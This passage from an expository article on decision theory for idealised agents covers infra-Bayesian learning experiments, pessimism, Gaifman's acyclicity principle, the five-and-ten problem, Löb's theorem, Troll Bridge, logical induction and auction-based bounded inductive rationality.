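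The theory's developers tend to think that agents shouldn't be expected to succeed when pseudocausality fails. An agent that learns must drop a hypothesis when it sees something the hypothesis rules out. With a perfect predictor, an agent that would take both boxes should never see the million, so if it does, it has reason to doubt its beliefs about the predictor. A critic replied that a learning agent should solve such problems anyway. The developers suspect that this is provably impossible, but they haven't proved it. If predictors always make some mistakes, the disagreement matters little in practice, although an agent may need a very long time to learn about situations that almost never occur.

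### A working infra-Bayesian agent

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes the first implementation of an infra-Bayesian learner, for simple problems in which only what the agent has learned carries over from one round to the next. A credal set is usually infinite, but the worst case always lies at one of its corners, so the program stores only the corners. In each round it applies the worst-case rule to a list of candidate policies and then updates its beliefs. If its set contains only one distribution, it behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent.

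In one experiment, the agent repeatedly chose between two slot-machine arms whose chances of paying out could change every round. The first arm's chance was between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent always chose the second, which guaranteed it at least a 0.4 chance of a payout each round. The Bayesian agents were each certain of one extreme combination of chances, and some chose the first arm. But as the paper acknowledges, a Bayesian agent that considered all the combinations equally likely would also have chosen the second, so the experiment mainly shows that a bad prior can mislead an agent.

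The agent also chose the best policy in Newcomb's problem with prizes of 1 and 10. It took one box when the predictor was right more than 55% of the time, and both boxes when the predictor was less accurate. However, the programmers had given it the prizes, the predictor's accuracy and how the prediction depended on its policy, so it had nothing to learn. Worst-case reasoning did not affect the result either. Any agent that used the policy-dependent formula would have made the same choices.

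A third experiment tested what happens when an agent is wrong about how dangerous its world is. One arm gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. In risky worlds, the agent sometimes lost 1,000 when it pulled the 70% arm (the reported results imply a chance of 1% per pull). Each Bayesian agent assigned a probability to being in a risky world, which was sometimes badly wrong, while the infra-Bayesian agent did not assign one.

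| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agent with the right prior did just as well as the infra-Bayesian one in risky worlds. Worst-case reasoning protected the agent only against having the wrong prior, and it added a lot of regret when the world was safe. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret on average, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 pulls made to avoid a trap that wasn't there. According to the paper, its agent's regret also still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the implementation doesn't achieve the kind of guarantee that Appel and Kosoy proved.

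### Pessimism

The safe worlds illustrate a common objection to the theory, which is that people don't plan for the worst possible outcome. For example, it is reasonable to plan lunch even though one might have a stroke in the next few seconds.

Infra-Bayesians reply that the agent assumes the worst only *within* each hypothesis and can give ordinary probabilities to the hypotheses themselves. Suppose it gives 0.95 to a hypothesis under which working normally is worth 1 and devoting everything to defences is worth 0.5. It gives the other 0.05 to a hypothesis under which a hidden enemy may do anything in its power, so that in the worst case working normally is worth 0 and defending is worth 0.4. Working normally scores 0.95 and defending scores 0.495, so the agent works normally. It would switch only if it gave the enemy a probability above 5/9. A hypothesis under which the agent is doomed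 whatever it does adds the same amount to every option's score, so it doesn't affect the choice.

This reply means the agent needs a prior again, which is part of what the theory was meant to avoid. But the long-run guarantee doesn't require the prior to be accurate. If the agent can learn the hypotheses it considers, it will eventually earn what any true one guarantees, even if it initially thought that hypothesis unlikely. The prior matters more in the short run. The agent in the third experiment had no prior over safe and risky worlds, and giving it one would have made it an ordinary Bayesian.

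Critics have also asked why the agent should assume the worst rather than the best. An agent that assumed the best, and counted contradictions as infinitely bad, would also take one box in Newcomb's problem. The developers agree, but point out that an optimistic agent has no lower bound on what it will earn. Newcomb's problem therefore gives no reason to prefer pessimism, and the case for it depends on the guarantees.

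### Is the infinite reward arbitrary?

Another critic said of the Nirvana trick that anyone who wants to ignore the cases where the prediction is wrong can simply cross them out. Adding an infinite reward and then ignoring it makes the theory appear to solve Newcomb's problem, when it only returns an assumption its user put in.

The developers answer that later versions of the theory no longer need the reward. In these versions, a hypothesis can give the possible outcomes a total probability of less than 1, and the probability of a contradiction disappears. They also found that the trick follows from the most natural way of turning a hypothesis about the whole world, including the agent, into one about what happens under each policy, so it looks less like a patch. But someone must still supply hypotheses about what the predictor responds to, and causal theorists would reject hypotheses that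 tie the contents of the box to the agent's choice.

The developers also reply that the critic has picked the wrong test. In a single game with known rules, one can exclude the impossible cases by hand. But a learner has to discover the rules, and Bell and colleagues showed that ordinary reinforcement learners can fail to find the best policy in repeated games of this kind. An infra-Bayesian agent would find it if the game satisfies pseudocausality and the agent can learn its hypotheses. This is a better argument for the theory than the solution to Newcomb's problem, although it describes what an ideal agent would achieve, not a practical algorithm.

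A mathematician who had spent three months studying infra-Bayesianism complained in a long critical review that the theory had many definitions but few theorems about what infra-Bayesian agents could do that AIXI couldn't. The reviewer thought it handled Newcomb-like problems well and probably improved on classical learning theory when the agent's hypotheses don't include the true world, but doubted that real AI systems would resemble any idealised agent closely enough for the theory to help control them. The reviewer advised newcomers to try solving the problems in their own way first.

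The regret bounds of 2024 and 2025 address part of this complaint, since they are concrete guarantees for agents without an exact model of their world. They don't address another gap the reviewer pointed out, that an agent may do irreversible damage while it is still learning. In Appel and Kosoy's setting, the same hypothesis holds in every round, so no mistake can permanently reduce what the agent can guarantee itself. This excludes an opponent that punishes the agent forever for its first move.

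## Reasoning about one's own choice by proof

An agent might use logic to work out what each of its options would lead to, instead of preparing for the worst. If the outcome depends on how the agent chooses, the agent has to reason about its own choice. That reasoning can go wrong even when the agent knows every rule of its world.

### A bonus for being irrational

Suppose one box holds \$10 and another is empty, and Adam may take one of them. An observer who reasons perfectly and always keeps his word has promised to add \$100 if Adam's choice is irrational. An option is rational if no other option pays more. Each box can be labeled rational or irrational, so there are four ways to label the two boxes.

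| \$10 box | Empty box | \$10 box pays | Empty box pays | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Rational | \$10 | \$0 | The empty box pays less, so it is irrational |
| Rational | Irrational | \$10 | \$100 | The empty box pays more, so both labels are wrong |
| Irrational | Rational | \$110 | \$0 | The \$10 box pays more, so both labels are wrong |
| Irrational | Irrational | \$110 | \$100 | The \$10 box pays more, so it is rational |

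None of the four is consistent. Lewis concluded from a similar contradiction that no predictor could openly reward irrational choices. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, argues that the observer can make the offer and may even have to pay. In his version both boxes hold \$10, and Adam may take one or both. Gaifman calls a choice rational if the chooser believes that no alternative is better. If Adam takes one box on a whim, while believing that taking both would be better, his choice is irrational and he gets \$110. But he can't take one box in order to get the bonus, because he would then believe that this was his best option, which would make the choice rational.

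Tossing a coin doesn't help. Adam can work out that a deliberate toss won't earn the bonus either, so taking both boxes is better. Gaifman concludes that Adam should ignore the offer and take the \$20. He compares the offer to the sentence "There is a finch in the garden, but Moore does not believe it", which anyone except Moore can coherently assert.

### The acyclicity principle

Gaifman's general rule is that an agent's reasons for choosing an option may refer to the options, but not to the agent's own choosing of them. He allows one exception, for choices meant to affect what other people think, such as going to the airport so that your friend will know you chose to come.

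Gaifman argues that people can bring about states of affairs but not their own reasons. You can try not to hurt a friend, but it makes no sense to try, as a separate project, not to hurt her intentionally. Likewise, Adam can take a box but can't make his reasons for taking it irrational. Gaifman also draws on Bertrand Russell's treatment of the liar paradox. Whether "the sentence on the board is false" is true depends on what is on the board, and if that is the same sentence, the question never gets an answer. He thinks a reason that appeals to the very choice it supports is defective in the same way.

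His example of a less obvious loop involves Eve, whose friend Clive wants to borrow \$1,000. By her own probabilities, lending has an expected utility of 8.9, compared with 0 for refusing. Cassandra warns her that Clive probably won't repay the full amount, and by Cassandra's probabilities, lending is worth −3.3. Eve gives Cassandra's opinion a weight of 0.8 because of her good record of predicting people. That makes lending worth −0.86, so Eve should refuse. But Cassandra has also predicted that Eve will lend the money anyway. If Eve refuses, that prediction fails and Cassandra's weight drops to 0.7, which makes lending worth 0.36. If Eve lends, the prediction succeeds and Cassandra's weight rises, which makes lending worth even less than −0.86.

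Gaifman says that Eve can't use Cassandra's advice to make a choice and also use that choice to judge the advice. She should leave the second prediction out of her deliberation and refuse the loan.

The principle severely limits how an agent can reason. While deliberating, the agent may not use forecasts of its own choice or give that choice a probability, which rules out the process that led the man in Damascus to 0.45. It must also treat everything its choice doesn't affect as independent of that choice. The friend with the broken car therefore couldn't use the warning that her repair would fail, because the warning makes her plan evidence about the engine.

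In the twin prisoner's dilemma, Gaifman rejects the argument that the other player reasons the same way and so will also cooperate. A player who accepts this argument can infer that the other will cooperate, which makes defecting better. Gaifman would accept cooperation only if independent facts showed that the two players' moves match.

The principle doesn't settle Newcomb's problem either, because the agent must first decide what its choice has a bearing on. Gaifman would take one box after seeing enough one-boxers get rich, because he would conclude that his choice has a bearing on the box's contents even though they are already in place. A causal theorist could accept the same principle and take both boxes.

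### The five-and-ten problem

A person may be able to ignore a thought about her own choice, but a program that searches for proofs can come across one by accident. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill and cares only about money. Let $A$ be the bill it takes and $U$ the amount it gets. The world is a simple program that sets $U$ to 5 if $A$ is 5, and to 10 if $A$ is 10. The agent knows both programs, and its own has three lines:

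1. Search for a long time for proofs of sentences of the form "if $A = 5$ then $U = x$, and if $A = 10$ then $U = y$", where $x$ and $y$ are 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds a proof with $x > y$, take the \$5.
3. Otherwise, take the \$10.

This looks safe, because the real values are 5 and 10. But if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the \$5.

The reason is *Löb's theorem*, which nLab's *Löb's theorem* describes as a generalization of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It concerns logical systems that are strong enough to reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove that $P$ would be true if $P$ were provable, then it can prove $P$. With $\Box P$ for "$P$ is provable", this is

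$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true" only when it can also prove $P$. Suppose a system could prove that it will never prove $0 = 1$. It could then prove "if $0 = 1$ is provable, then $0 = 1$", because it could prove that the first half is false. By the theorem, it could then prove $0 = 1$. So a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

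In the five-and-ten problem, let $P$ be the sentence "if $A = 5$ then $U = 5$, and if $A = 10$ then $U = 0$".

1. Suppose $P$ is provable. The agent will then find a proof in which the \$5 comes out better, so it will take the \$5.
2. It gets 5, which makes the first half of $P$ true.
3. It doesn't take the \$10. In logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of $P$ is also true.
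4. Therefore, if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true. The agent's logic can prove this, because the argument relies only on the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, $P$ is provable. The agent finds a proof and takes the \$5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. The agent hasn't made a logical error. "If $A = 10$ then $U = 0$" is true, but only because the agent never takes the \$10. "If $A = 10$ then $U = 1{,}000{,}000$" is true for the same reason.

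The agent's choice therefore prevents the only test that could refute its belief. The woman who kept betting on green was in a similar self-confirming equilibrium, but her belief about black was false, and a few hundred bets would have corrected it. The agent's belief is true for as long as the agent acts on it. Thinking longer leads to a worse choice, since an agent with too little time to find the proof would take the \$10.

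The agent could instead look for the shortest proofs first and act on whichever it finds. In a world this simple, it would quickly prove the real payoffs and take the \$10. But in a more complicated world, the proof of the real payoffs gets longer, while the spurious proof can stay short because it doesn't depend on the world's details.

A commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* finds this unsurprising and attributes the problem to using the "if" of logic in place of the "if" in "what would happen if I took the \$10?" This seems right, but it leaves open how an agent should answer that question. The agent's program makes it mathematically impossible for the agent to take the \$10, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that most accounts of counterfactuals don't cover logical impossibilities. Conditional probabilities don't help, because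 an agent certain that it won't take the \$10 would have to divide by zero.

### Acting against any proof of one's choice

One remedy is the *chicken rule*. If the agent ever proves that it won't take some action, it takes that action immediately.

This rule prevents the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. The agent can prove from the world's program that taking the \$10 yields 10. If it also proved that taking the \$10 yields 0, it could infer that it won't take the \$10. The rule would then make it take the \$10, and its logic would have proved something false about what a program does, which a consistent logic of this kind can't do. So if the agent's logic is consistent and its search is long enough, it never finds a proof that taking the \$10 yields 0, and it can safely take the action with the highest payoff it can prove.

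### Troll Bridge

This guarantee depends on the consistency of the agent's logic, which the agent can't prove. Demski's forum post *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, shows a problem this causes. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the simplest version, the troll blows it up if the agent crosses and the agent's logic, ordinary arithmetic, is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, being on the bridge when it explodes is worth −10, and staying away is worth 0. Almost all mathematicians believe arithmetic is consistent, and if it is, the bridge is safe.

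The agent chooses the action with the highest payoff it can prove. Let $Q$ be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose $Q$ is provable, and the agent crosses anyway.
2. It would do so only if it had also proved that crossing yields 0 or 10.
3. Its logic would then have proved two different payoffs for something it actually does, so its logic is inconsistent.
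4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if $Q$ is provable, $Q$ is true. By Löb's theorem, $Q$ is provable.

The agent can also prove that staying away yields 0, so it never crosses.

### Is refusing to cross a mistake?

This agent acts only on what it can prove. It can't prove that its logic is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe, and Demski doesn't fault it for staying away. But he thinks it should be unsure what would happen if it crossed. Instead, it is certain of an explosion, as if stepping onto the bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent.

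One commenter thinks the reasoning is sane. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its own logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the agent should not cross.

Demski replies with an example from chess. Suppose you can force checkmate in four moves by putting your queen in danger. You might reason that only poor players endanger their queens, that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, and that you should therefore keep the queen safe. He later concedes that a bad-looking move can be a reason to expect more bad moves. But he thinks the argument is circular if the move looks bad only because you expect to play badly after it.

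The mistake is clearer in a version with probabilities. This agent gives probability zero to anything its logic can refute. It normally maximises expected utility, but under a version of the chicken rule it crosses if it gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for that reason. If the agent thought that crossing would lead to an explosion with probability $p$, crossing would have an expected utility of $10 - 20p$, and the agent should cross whenever $p$ is below one half. But the agent becomes certain by a similar proof that crossing leads to an explosion, so it would stay away even if the explosion had a utility of $-0.000001$.

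Demski reports that some defenders of proof-based reasoning accept that, in this problem, the agent's action controls whether arithmetic is consistent. They conclude that the agent reasons well and the problem is unfair. That conclusion is hard to accept in the version with probabilities, where the agent gives up a gain of 10 to avoid a tiny loss that almost certainly wouldn't happen.

Another commenter argues, more convincingly, that someone who knows the agent's program and sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, but that the agent shouldn't use the same inference to decide whether to cross. Demski likewise compares the agent to an evidential decision theorist, who treats an action as evidence about the world. Nozick's man who chose baseball to avoid an inherited disease made a similar inference. The problem is hard to avoid because an agent without the chicken rule is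 exposed to spurious proofs, while an agent with it may cross for the kind of reason that the troll punishes.

### Exploring at random

An agent can also learn the results of its actions by occasionally choosing at random. If it faces the five-and-ten problem many times and chooses at random in 2% of the rounds, it will sometimes take the \$10 and see that it gets 10. It must not be able to predict which rounds will be random, or it could treat them as a special case and learn nothing about the others.

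But as with the test of self-driving cars, exploration reveals only what an action leads to *when the agent is exploring*. Suppose the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random, and lets it pass when it crosses deliberately. If the agent explores in 2% of rounds by tossing a coin, it crosses at random in 1% of them. An agent that starts out pessimistic never crosses deliberately, so every crossing ends in an explosion, and it correctly records an average of −10. An agent that starts out optimistic crosses deliberately in 98% of rounds, and its crossings average about 9.8. Each agent's estimate matches its experience, although both face the same troll.

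Demski finds this less troubling than the original problem, since a learner that does no logical reasoning can still get across if it starts out optimistic enough. Optimism isn't enough for an exploring agent that also searches for proofs. If it proves that crossing is bad, it crosses only when it explores or when the chicken rule applies, and the troll punishes both. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing is bad.

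Exploration can also make a bad action look good, as it did for the learner that sometimes took both boxes at random. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an applicant for a security guard job gets away with a single random theft because the interviewer can't foresee it, but wouldn't be hired if stealing were a habit.

### Betting on logical facts

*Logical induction*, developed by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that the agent hasn't yet proved or refuted. It works like a market in which simple programs trade shares that pay \$1 if a statement is true, and the share prices serve as probabilities. The method guarantees that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The prices must therefore eventually change to remove any pattern in the agent's mistakes that such a trader could profit from forever.

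An agent could use these prices to estimate what it would get from each bill. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, points out that this doesn't guarantee the agent will learn to take the \$10. A trader who bets that the \$10 would turn out badly loses money only if the agent takes it. If such traders start out rich enough, the agent takes the \$5 and their bets are never tested. Demski noted when discussing FixDT that decision markets have the same weakness, because traders get their money back on any option that nobody chooses.

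If the agent sometimes explores, these bets do cost money, and it can learn to take the \$10. But Demski claims that an exploring agent still fails at Troll Bridge. It might cross safely for a long time, getting 10 each time, then discover the proof and never deliberately cross again. He doesn't give the proof for this case, and some readers doubt that the argument works for agents that can search only finitely many proofs.

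### Hypotheses that bid for control

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids the question of what an untaken action would have yielded. Its agent faces a series of decisions, with rewards between 0 and 1. The agent considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option for every decision and promises a reward for taking it. The agent also makes its own estimate of the reward it will get. It is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions.

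*No overestimation:* if $\alpha_t$ is the agent's estimate in round $t$ and $r_t$ its reward, its estimates must not be too high on average in the long run:

$$\limsup_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\alpha_t - r_t) \le 0$$

*Coverage:* if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent may go on rejecting it only if tests show that it breaks its promises. To test it, the agent has to follow its recommendation. If $M$ is the set of rounds in which the agent does so, and $h_t$ is what the hypothesis promises, then its record up to round $T$,

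$$\sum_{t \in M,\; t \le T} (r_t - h_t)$$

must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

An auction can produce such an agent. In each round, every hypothesis bids up to the reward it predicts, but no more than it has in its account. The highest bidder controls the agent's choice, pays its bid and collects the reward. A hypothesis loses money if it predicts too much reward, but stays solvent if its predictions are borne out. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so one that has gone broke eventually gets another chance. The allowances shrink over time, but each hypothesis's total grows without limit.

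In the five-and-ten problem, let the \$5 be worth 0.5 and the \$10 be worth 1. A hypothesis that recommends the \$10 and promises 1 is always accurate, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. A pessimistic hypothesis can't block it the way a pessimistic trader in a decision market could. To keep the agent from taking the \$10, the pessimistic hypothesis would have to recommend the \$5 and outbid the accurate one, and it would lose money every time it bid more than 0.5.

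Oesterheld and colleagues also consider a choice between a safe option, which always gives a reward of 0.5, and a risky option, which gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option and 0 otherwise. If the agent knew both rewards, it would choose the better option, and that choice would make it the worse one. In the auction, a hypothesis that recommends the risky option gets 0 whenever it wins, so the agent learns to take the safe option almost always. This leaves a regret of 0.5 in every round, because the risky option would have given 1. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that low regret is the wrong requirement here, and they don't require agents to randomize to achieve it.

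They prove that if the agent can efficiently identify an option that pays at least a certain amount whenever chosen, its average reward will eventually be at least that amount. The same holds for an option whose payoff is unpredictable in practice, such as a bet on a remote binary digit of $\pi$, which the agent learns to value at one half. In Newcomb's problem, the agent learns to take one box. Two such agents playing the prisoner's dilemma can learn to cooperate almost all the time, but they can also settle on outcomes barely better than mutual defection.

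The agent needs only slightly more computing time than its hypotheses do, whereas no program can compute a reflective oracle. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, which may be very long. In one allowance scheme that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, hypothesis $i$ receives $1/(n i^2)$ in round $n$. Suppose the first hypothesis recommends the \$5 and bids 0.5, and only the tenth recommends the \$10. The tenth would need about $3 \times 10^{21}$ rounds to save enough to outbid the first. Replacing $n$ with $\sqrt{n}$ would satisfy the same conditions and reduce the wait to about 660 rounds, but it would allow the agent to overestimate its rewards by more in the meantime.

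The guarantees also don't protect the agent in a world where rare actions have different results from habitual ones. Suppose a troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent has stayed away in more than half of the earlier rounds. An explosion is worth 0, staying away 0.5 and a safe crossing 1. An agent that crosses from the start earns 1 in every round. An agent that starts by staying away keeps testing the hypothesis "cross and get 1", but it tests so rarely that every test ends in an explosion, and it averages about 0.5. Both agents meet the two conditions. The second agent could make the bridge safe by crossing repeatedly until it had crossed in half of all rounds, but each of those crossings would earn 0, and only the immediate reward of each choice matters in the theory.
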